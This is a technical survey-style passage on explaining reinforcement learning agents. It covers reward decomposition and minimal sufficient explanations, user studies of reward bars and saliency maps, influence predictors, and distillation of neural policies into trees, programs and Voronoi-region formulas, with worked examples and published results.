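Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its reward has parts for reaching a goal, meeting a hazard and using fuel:

| | Goal | Hazard | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Right | 8 | −6 | −1 | 1 |
| Left minus right | −2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |

The agent goes left. The bottom row is a *reward difference explanation*, which Juozapaitis and colleagues define for any two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ as the list of differences

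$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

They display it as a bar chart with one bar for each reward type. A chart with ten or more bars could overwhelm people, so they also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice. It starts from the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c| = 2 + 1 = 3$$

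The positive half of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs $d$:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

Here the hazard is enough by itself, since 5 is greater than 3. The negative half shows why every reason in the positive half is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that would outweigh the positive half if its weakest member were missing:

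$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c - \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

With only the hazard in the positive half, $v$ is $5 - 5 = 0$, and either disadvantage would be enough. The rule for ties prefers the larger one, which is the goal. In words, the explanation is:

> The agent went left to avoid the hazard, although it expects to earn less from the goal.

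A larger case shows how the two halves depend on each other. If an action has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 4 and 2, the advantages of 5 and 3 together outweigh the total disadvantage of 6. Without the 3, only 5 would remain, and only the two disadvantages together exceed that. The explanation therefore leaves out only the advantage of 1.

The hazard value of −6 is a discounted average over the future, so it could represent a small penalty at the next step or a large one much later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that also splits each part by time step, so an explanation could include the predicted time of the hazard.

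A developer can also use the table to estimate how a change in the rewards would affect the agent's choice. With half the penalty for hazards, the totals would be 3.5 for left and 4 for right, so the agent would go right if it still behaved the same way after each turn. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, warn that the separate values hold only for the present policy. An agent retrained with the smaller penalty might behave differently after either turn, and then all six numbers could change.

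### Errors in the learned parts

Researchers had already split rewards to speed up learning, and Juozapaitis and colleagues found that some of the older algorithms produce misleading explanations. The algorithms differ in what each part assumes the agent will do next:

| Algorithm | Assumed future behaviour | Effect on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The agent pursues that part alone | The parts may describe futures that cannot all happen |
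| drSARSA | The agent keeps exploring at random, as in training | The parts include the cost of random mistakes |
| drQ | The agent takes the action with the best total | The parts describe the agent's actual policy |

HRA and drQ differ in one term of their updates. After an action that leads to state $s'$, HRA moves $Q_c$ towards $r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$, while drQ moves it towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+)$, where $a^+$ is the action with the highest total in $s'$.

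In the five-by-five grid, for example, HRA would learn that the step west from the cell below B has a value of 17.8 for rewards from A and 13.5 for rewards from B. The second value is correct only if the agent then turns round and keeps returning to B for ever. Under the best policy it never visits B, so the correct values are 17.8 and 0.

Juozapaitis and colleagues observed a worse result in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. An HRA agent directly below a treasure walked into the wall beside it and stayed there until the episode ended. Its value for gold was calculated as if it would collect gold after hitting the wall, and its value for treasure as if it would still collect the treasure. Going up would have ended the episode with the treasure alone, so hitting the wall always had the higher total value. The reward bars correctly showed how the agent chose,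 because their sum determined the action, but they were wrong about what it would earn. A developer can use such bars to find the fault, but a passenger who wants to know what will happen needs bars that predict the rewards correctly.

The other two algorithms learned the best policy in Cliffworld, and their separate values were very close to the correct ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that drQ converges to the correct value for every part when a table stores the values and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks, which most agents use.

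### What developers found in the parts

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The agent gets 100 points for landing safely, loses 100 for crashing and loses smaller amounts for using fuel. It also gets *shaping rewards*, which guide it during training, such as one for getting closer to the pad. When the agent fired the main engine near the ground, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although Juozapaitis and colleagues had expected the crash penalty to matter most. The agent landed well, but the rewards its designers cared about hardly affected its decisions.

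The separate values also exposed a fault in the training software that a single total would probably have hidden. HRA's network predicted large positive values for the speed penalty, which can never be positive. The researchers traced this to Adam, the standard program that adjusts the network. Adam had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them.

MacGlashan and colleagues extended decomposition to *actor-critic* agents, which learn a policy and Q-values together and can control continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. They found a similar error in Lunar Lander, where the predicted crash penalty drifted above zero once the agent had learned to land. Forcing this prediction to stay negative made it easier to interpret without changing the agent's performance. The predictions for the landing reward also stayed flat after touchdown, because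 the simulator waits many steps before giving that reward and the agent's inputs did not change during the wait. Adding an input that measured how long the craft had been motionless improved the predictions.

A part with a large value may still have no effect on the choice. If the agent expects 100 points from the goal whichever action it takes, the goal cannot explain why it chose one of them. A reward difference avoids this problem when there are two actions to compare, but a robot that can apply any force has no single rejected action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure *influence*, which amounts to how steeply a part's value changes as the action changes. In one run on an obstacle course, the reward for moving forward had more influence on a two-legged robot than the penalty for falling, until the robot came close to a pit and the penalty had more influence.

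Learning many values is harder than learning one. In tests on eight environments, a simple version of the decomposed agent scored well below the ordinary one. After two changes to the training procedure, the decomposed agent did slightly better than the ordinary one overall.

### Lay users with reward bars and saliency maps

The developers in these cases already understood Q-values. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) provides early evidence on other people. Its 124 participants were recruited at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simplified strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects, such as an enemy fort or a friendly town, and the participants predicted which. They then saw the agent's choice. One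 group also saw reward bars for six reward types, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw no explanation.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone significantly improved scores. Across all groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The researchers assigned explanations to whole sessions rather than to individuals, so anything that affected one session could have distorted these comparisons.

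People learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for damaging its friends even when it was attacking enemies. This was the kind of error seen with drSARSA. The agent had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its values were calculated as if it would keep doing so. The bars helped people without technical training find a real fault, but few who saw them mentioned it.

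Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve with practice. On three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. On another, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong, apparently because the agent's own health mattered and the bars did not show it. Participants had at least eight minutes for each decision, yet the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A forestry robot's operator, with only seconds to decide, could not use such a display.

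Reward bars are more helpful when people want to know an agent's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues tested this in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), with 127 people for a driving game and 159 for Pacman. Participants decided which of two rewards an agent valued more, such as driving fast or keeping to the right. Some saw reward bars for selected moments and others saw short videos. Those who saw the bars identified priorities significantly better in both games, but were not clearly more satisfied or confident.

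Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well, since the bars showed the rewards that participants had to rank. Even so, some priorities remained hard to see. One Pacman agent valued eating ghosts slightly more than ordinary pills, but at most 31% of any group recognised this, about the rate expected from guessing among the three possible answers. The agents also used HRA, so their bars may have been wrong about future rewards. The study could not have revealed such errors because participants judged the agents' priorities, not the rewards the agents would earn.

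### Adding predictors beside the agent

Reward decomposition changes the agent itself. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent's architecture unchanged and train separate networks called *influence predictors* beside it. Each predictor learns from the agent's experience but receives only one type of reward, such as the penalty for falling down stairs. It never chooses an action. In the simpler of their two experiments, it learns

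$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

To explain why a robot did not go up, a program simulates the robot's path and a path that begins with going up. It then compares the average influence of each reward along the two paths and states the result in a sentence, for example that going up passes close to the stairs and going down feels safer.

The formula has a drawback similar to HRA's. Because of the absolute value and the maximum, each predictor is calculated as if the agent were heading straight for its reward, even if the reward is a penalty. With a penalty of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, stairs the robot could reach with its third action have an influence of 8.1, whether or not it would ever go there. A high influence therefore means that the stairs are close, even if the robot is unlikely to fall. If the robot never slips, reward decomposition would give the stairs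 a value of 0 on a path that passes them safely, while the influence predictor could still make that path seem dangerous.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the explanations on 81 people in a small grid with coloured objects, some of which were dangerous. Participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down. In the first round, the program decided which objects were dangerous only after each participant had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. These are the results for the next two rounds:

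| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Found the explanation useful |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% | 81% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 67% | 48% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 63% | 32% |
| None | 55% | – |

Each group had about 20 people, and the only significant difference in correct predictions was between experiential explanations and no explanation. Participants were significantly more likely to find experiential explanations useful than Q-values or heat maps. However, experiential explanations identified the dangerous objects, while Q-values and heat maps did not. A participant who learned that blue squares were dangerous could solve the next puzzle without knowing anything about influence. A comparison group told only that fact would show whether the predictors add anything.

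The researchers also checked fidelity by adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones. The result identified the agent's action 72% of the time, or 83% where at least one influence was strong. Their second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent has to make tools and find a diamond. They used a different algorithm to train 15 predictors on the agent's own behaviour, and the predictors' combined values differed from the agent's by about 3% over nine runs. This match is much closer, but it is between values rather than actions, and the paper reports no user results for Crafter.

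The method works with any learning algorithm, but the predictors need data from the agent's training. A company with a finished agent would need to repeat the training or have kept a record of it. It would also need a simulator or a learned model of the world to generate the two paths.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining the agent. A language model reads the program code that computes the reward and rewrites it to return each part separately. A simulator then runs the finished agent forward and adds up the parts. Reward decomposition can therefore be used even when no one is willing to retrain the agent, provided the reward code and a simulator are available. The result is a forecast of the rewards the agent will receive, not a record of how it chose. Engineers can check that the parts always add up to the original reward, but this does not prove that the language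 model named them sensibly.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the method on a system of four connected water tanks, where the agent had to keep the water in two of them at set levels. The explanation showed that the agent first corrected the water level in the second tank and later in both. The best language model matched about 97% of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation, but the researchers did not test the explanations on users.

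### Trade-offs between objectives

Sometimes the user decides how much each reward matters. A robot's owner might value speed and low energy use equally today and prefer low energy use tomorrow. In *multi-objective* reinforcement learning, the agent receives these preferences as weights and adapts its behaviour to them. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to identify which of the agent's recurring behaviours serve which objective.

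They record a trained agent under one set of weights and cut the recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps. A clustering program then groups similar pieces. Next, they train a smaller agent to imitate all the recordings, and further agents on the same recordings with one group missing each time. If the robot becomes faster without a certain group, that type of movement was presumably holding it back. These are the results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, when speed and energy saving count equally:

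| Recordings used in training | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Videos of typical pieces showed short, slow hops in group 0 and longer, faster strides in groups 1 and 2. These movements fit the scores for groups 0 and 2, although the paper's discussion section reverses the result for group 0. They do not fit the score for group 1, since removing fast strides should not have made the robot faster.

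To measure the effect on the trade-off, Rajapakse and colleagues calculate the relative loss in each objective, $\Delta R^1$ and $\Delta R^2$, and combine the losses with the user's weights:

$$\text{score} = |\,w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^2\,|$$

If the weights are equal, a habit that helps both objectives about equally therefore scores close to zero. One test used equal weights and a four-legged robot that earned rewards for distance in two directions. Removing the robot's fast diagonal movement reduced both rewards by 13% to 14%, but the movement scored only 0.004. The score helps find conflicts, but a developer who relied on it alone would overlook one of the robot's most useful movements.

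The explanation also depends on how well the smaller agent imitates the original. With a simulated swimmer and a preference for saving energy, the smaller agent earned 36% more for speed than the original. Removing any one group changed that reward by at most 28%, so the imitation error was larger than the effects to be explained. The tables don't show how much results vary across repeated training, so small differences are hard to interpret. TREX also needs a new agent for every group. Nobody has yet tested whether its explanations help users choose their weights.

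Unlike reward decomposition, TREX cannot explain a single action. It is better suited to recurring patterns, such as the behaviours that Rachum and colleagues want researchers to explain. TREX does not label the patterns, so a person has to watch the videos and decide what the movements in each group have in common.

### Rewards without useful parts

If an agent's only reward is 1 point for winning a game, reward decomposition produces a chart with one bar. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, replace the reward types with features of the future that people choose, such as how much fuel a spacecraft will use or how far it will tilt. The agent learns to predict these features and has to calculate its Q-values from the predictions, so its decisions depend on them. Even if the calculation isn't a simple sum, a method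 called integrated gradients can weight the differences between two actions' predictions so that they add up exactly to the difference between the two Q-values. Lin and colleagues can then find a minimal sufficient explanation as before. Someone still has to supply the features, and an agent with poorly chosen ones may not be able to learn a good policy.

A program can also learn to divide the reward on its own. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent for the submarine game Seaquest that learned two reward channels without labels. The researchers used saliency maps to interpret the channels and concluded that one was mainly about refilling oxygen and the other about shooting sharks. Atrey, Clary and Jensen found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) that interpretations of saliency maps are often subjective and impossible to disprove, so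 these conclusions need independent tests.

Even a reward with natural parts can be divided in several ways, and the division affects the explanation. In the example of going left or right, suppose engineers had split the hazard into rocks and deep water, each with a difference of +2.5. Neither alone would outweigh the total disadvantage of 3, so the minimal sufficient explanation would need both reasons instead of one, even though the agent's behaviour and total Q-values would be the same.

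The parts of a reward may also mean nothing to the person who receives the explanation. In Lunar Lander, the craft may have fired its engine because this improved the shaping reward for speed. A developer can use that explanation to correct the design, but a passenger would want to know whether the craft was coming down too fast to land safely. The water-tank agent's reward contains squared errors in the water levels, which an operator would have to translate into centimetres too high or too low.

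Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which reward types make sense to them and dividing the reward into those types. This would help if the reward already covers what users care about and only the labels are unfamiliar. A forester, however, might want to know why the robot drove over young trees. If its reward includes only distance and getting stuck, the explanation can show that the route was shorter and less likely to get the robot stuck. Engineers would have to add a penalty for damaging trees and retrain the robot before the trees could affect its choice.

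## Replacing a neural policy with a readable one

Reward bars and counterfactuals explain some of what a neural network does but leave the network itself unreadable. Engineers can also build a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short list of formulas. They can run this policy instead of the network, or keep the network and use the policy to explain it.

One way to obtain such a policy is *policy distillation*, which means training a surrogate to imitate a finished agent. According to *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025), researchers first used it to combine one or more agents in a single, usually smaller network, not to explain them.

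### One formula for each region

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) distils agents trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force of an engine. TD3 trains one network to choose actions and another, the *critic*, to estimate their Q-values. A policy may be simple in most situations and complicated in a few, so the method divides the set of possible states into regions and fits a simple formula in each.

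The regions come from *Voronoi quantization*. Each region has a reference point, called a codeword, and every state belongs to the region with the nearest codeword, much as a city might assign each house to the nearest fire station. For codewords $c_1, \ldots, c_m$, region $i$ is

$$R_i = \{x : \|x - c_i\| \le \|x - c_j\| \text{ for all } j \ne i\}$$

Within a region, each part $a_k$ of the action is a weighted sum of the state variables $s_j$ plus a constant:

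$$a_k = \sum_j w_{j,k}\, s_j + b_k$$

The program builds the regions in five steps:

1. It records the original agent's states and actions over 100 episodes.
2. It starts with a single region and fits one formula to all the recordings.
3. In each region, it picks out the states beyond a minimum distance from the codeword. For each one, it calculates the formula's action and looks up the critic's Q-value for that action.
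4. It keeps the states with the lowest Q-values (50% to 80% of them, depending on the environment), groups them into clusters and makes the cluster centres the codewords of new regions.
5. It reassigns the recordings to the regions, refits the formulas and repeats the process.

In MountainCar, a weak car has to climb a hill on its right, and must first back up the slope on its left to gain speed. One run produced three rules for the force $F$, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity:

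| Codeword (position, velocity) | Force |
|---|---|
| −0.880, 0.002 | $F = -8.972x + 30.034v - 6.660$ |
| −0.573, 0.000 | $F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$ |
| −0.175, 0.044 | $F = 1$ |

A car standing still at −0.5 is in the middle region, where the formula gives a force of −0.64, so the car backs to the left. If it passes the same place moving right at 0.03, the force is 0.55, and the car accelerates up the hill. Near the top, the car is always pushed right with full force. An engineer can work out these forces with a pocket calculator and check what the car would do from a new starting position.

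### What the critic contributes

The researchers compared the surrogates with the original agents and with a variant that places new codewords at random. These are the averages over 20 runs:

| Environment | Original return | Critic-driven: return | Critic-driven: regions | Random: return | Random: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal (walk around a pit) | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
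| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker (two-legged robot) | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic-driven surrogates came close to the original return in three environments but lost more than a quarter of it in BipedalWalker. They used far fewer regions than the random variant, but the random variant may have kept adding regions it did not need. Stopping it at 56 regions in LunarLander would show how much the critic helps. The comparison also did not include decision trees, the most common alternative, so it cannot show whether Voronoi regions are better.

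The method's use of the critic is also questionable, because it looks for low Q-values, and a low value can mean a bad situation rather than a bad action. In the five-by-five grid, the correct move in the bottom right corner has a Q-value of 11.7. A wrong move south from the cell below A has a higher Q-value, 17.8, although going north would be worth 22.0. The method would therefore add a region around the corner, where the action is already correct. Subtracting the Q-value of the surrogate's action from that of the original's would give 0 in the corner and 4.2 below A, which identifies the mistake. This would be easy to calculate because the recordings already contain the original's actions.

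An earlier version, *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025), did not use the critic and instead added regions where the surrogate's actions differed most from the original policy's. In SimpleGoal, the average return fell from 16.6 to 12.7, and a surrogate with 13 regions still walked into the pit from several places. A small error in direction that is harmless in open space can send the agent into a nearby pit, which is a good reason to take Q-values into account.

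A policy with few regions can still be hard to read. BipedalWalker has 24 state variables and four joints to control, so each region needs four formulas with 25 numbers each, or about 11,700 numbers across 117 regions. A reader would also have to compare the distances to 117 codewords to find out which formulas apply. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between regions may be too complex to give any insight. The borders also depend on the units of measurement unless engineers first put all the variables on a common scale.

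### Trees and programs

A decision tree has simpler borders between actions. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the velocity is below zero, and ends with an action. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) traces trees for reinforcement learning back to UTree, a 1997 method that grew a tree while the agent trained. Such methods could not take advantage of neural networks, but in 2018 two papers did so by using a trained network as a teacher.

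*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method for distilling a policy into a tree. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies whose safety they could prove, so they used trees, which are much easier to check than networks. VIPER builds on DAgger, an older imitation method. A surrogate trained only on recordings of the original policy may make a mistake and reach a state that the original never visited, where it has no example to follow. DAgger therefore runs the surrogate, records what the original would do in the states the surrogate reaches, and adds these examples to the training data.

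VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. The weight is the difference between the value of the state and the Q-value of the worst action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score in the video game Pong, while DAgger needed one with 7,967. Few people would read even the smaller tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also shows that VIPER's trees are not the best possible compromise between size and performance.

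The other paper, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), distilled a racing agent into a short program. Engineers write a *sketch*, which specifies the form the program may take, and a search then looks for the program that behaves most like the network. The rule for acceleration uses only two of 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The programs drove less well than the network but more smoothly, and they transferred better to new tracks. People can also edit a readable program by hand, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows with programs distilled from game-playing agents.

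### Learning a readable policy from the start

Distillation is unnecessary if the agent learns a readable policy directly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams et al., 2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree with the same kind of algorithm that usually trains a neural network. The critic, needed only during training, is still a neural network. Because the tree that people read also chooses the agent's actions, SYMPOL avoids the mismatch that distillation can introduce between a tree and the network it copies.

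SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average. In a pendulum task, they scored −323, while distilled trees of two sizes scored −1,251 and −854 and a network scored −191. In MountainCar, the distilled trees did slightly better than SYMPOL's. In LunarLander, SYMPOL's trees scored −57, better than the distilled trees but far below the network's 241. The Voronoi surrogates lost much less performance in the version of LunarLander they were tested on, perhaps because each region has formulas that adjust the force continuously.

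A readable tree can also expose a fault. In DistShift, a small grid, SYMPOL's agent reached the goal every time, but the tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with both in random positions, and the new tree included a test for the goal.

The choice of method depends on what the original agent can supply:

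| Method | What it needs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | Recorded states and actions | Any |
| DAgger | The original agent and a simulator | Any |
| VIPER | The original agent, a simulator and Q-values | A list of separate actions |
| EXPLAIN | Recordings with a Q-value for every action | A list of separate actions |
| Critic-driven Voronoi regions | Recordings and the critic | Continuous |
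| SYMPOL | An environment in which to train a new agent | Either |

Dispoto and colleagues' method, EXPLAIN, also concentrates on high-stakes decisions. Their main example is a trading agent. Whether it buys or sells usually makes little difference, but a sudden price change can make one choice much better. From the agent's recordings, EXPLAIN learned the simple rule of buying when the best price attracts more offers to buy than to sell, and selling otherwise.

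VIPER's weights depend on Q-values, which rules out some agents. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, could not use them with PPO, a common algorithm that does not learn Q-values, or with SAC, which has continuous actions. Bastani and colleagues work around the lack of Q-values by using the logarithm of each action's probability instead. This measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, which may differ from how much reward depends on the choice.

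Kohler and colleagues also trained about 40,000 surrogates and found that copying recordings worked less well than DAgger in control and robot tasks. The Voronoi method has the same weakness because it learns only from recordings of the original policy. That may be one reason for its losses in BipedalWalker, where a surrogate that stumbles could soon be in a posture missing from the recordings.

### Agreement, return and reasons

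Suppose a surrogate chooses the same action as the original 95% of the time. If the mismatches are independent, the probability of completing 20 steps without one is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If mismatches were independent, the surrogate would have to match 99.7% of actions to have a 95% chance of completing 20 steps without one, but they rarely are. If they all occur in one unusual situation, most episodes may have none. If one mismatch leads to unfamiliar states, others will probably follow, and a match rate measured on recordings of the original policy will be too high. With continuous actions, such as forces, the two policies almost never choose identical values, so researchers have to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch.

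High agreement does not guarantee a high return, as the rule "always go west" showed in the five-by-five grid. Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to prove how large the gap can be. The best policy walks left and turns down just before the end to collect a large reward, and a slightly smaller reward lies at the far right. In a version with ten steps, a surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the best policy only once, at the turn, but it earns nothing and so would be a terrible replacement. A surrogate that always goes right can earn 29.5 out of a possible 30, but it would be a terrible explanation of the best policy because the two agree only at the last step.

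A tree can also match the network's high return but behave differently. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER's 31-node tree earned a perfect score in 50 test games, as the original network had. A proof program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball, though the network did not. Someone who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault that the network did not have. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore measures *chattering* (rapid switching between actions that could wear out a motor) as well as success, even though its tree completed the task every time.

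A surrogate may agree perfectly with the network and earn the same return, but base its actions on different information. Suppose the forestry robot's network avoids a hollow because its camera shows standing water, while the surrogate avoids it because the map shows low ground. If every low place in the recordings was wet, the two will agree throughout the recordings. In a dry summer, the network would drive straight across the hollow, while the surrogate would still go around it. Removing the water from the camera image would reveal the difference.

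Which tests matter most depends on how people use the surrogate. If the surrogate replaces the network, its return and safety matter most, and its formulas give the true reasons for its actions. If the network still chooses the actions, the surrogate must match both those actions and the reasons for them. Deproost and colleagues report returns but no rate of agreement, so their results support using the formulas as a controller more than as an explanation of the original agent. They also did not test whether people understand the formulas.

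### Scoring explanations by computation

*XRL-Bench* tests faithfulness to an agent's reasons without human participants. It compares seven feature attribution methods, using six games and five measures:

| Measure | What the program does | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Replaces the most important features with a fixed value, such as zero, and checks how often the action stays the same | Lower |
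| AUM | Does the same with the least important features | Higher |
| PGI | Adds a little noise to the most important features and measures the change in the agent's output | Higher |
| PGU | Does the same with the least important features | Lower |
| RIS | Changes the state slightly and measures how much the explanation changes | Lower |

The first four measure fidelity, but they do not always agree. In LunarLander, TabularSHAP ranked first of the seven methods on AIM and AUM but fifth on PGI and PGU, and TabularLIME's ranks were the reverse. The researchers attribute this to the noise, which can affect a complex network unpredictably. Replacing features with zero is also a problem, because a height of zero means the lander is on the ground. The researchers also calculated each score with two definitions of importance and reported only the better result.

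Stability does not guarantee quality either. An explanation that always lists the same features in the same order would get a perfect RIS score, even if it had nothing to do with the agent's decision.

The benchmark deliberately leaves out human judgement. The researchers argue that testers differ in skill, that studies take time and money, and that people tend to prefer simple, persuasive explanations. These are good reasons to measure fidelity separately, but the scores then don't account for the reader. One of the games, a basketball simulation, has 520 state features. A correct ranking of them would get the same score whether the features had clear names or only numbers, and whether the reader had a week or two seconds to study it. In speed tests on the same game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation and TabularLIME about 10, but neither figure includes the time a person needs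 to understand the result.

Computed measures of readability are much cheaper than a user study, but they have the same limit of treating a forester and a programmer as the same reader. Kohler and colleagues translate each policy into a plain program, then measure its size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy and its running time to estimate the effort of working out one action. A large tree can therefore be hard to read in full but easy to follow for a single decision. No type of policy gave the best balance of readability and return in every task.

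How useful an explanation is can depend on who reads it, as a case from the game company NetEase shows. Its bots in *Naraka: Bladepoint* kept repeating an ordinary attack instead of following it with a special move. The company used TabularSHAP, which trains a collection of trees to imitate the agent and then scores the features these trees use. The scores showed that the main reason was a variable marking the special move as unavailable. The engineers knew what the variable meant and traced the problem to a programming error that stopped the game from recognising, after an attack, that the bot was still on the ground. After they fixed it, the bots learned the combination. A player who saw the same scores might have concluded that the bot was obeying the rules.
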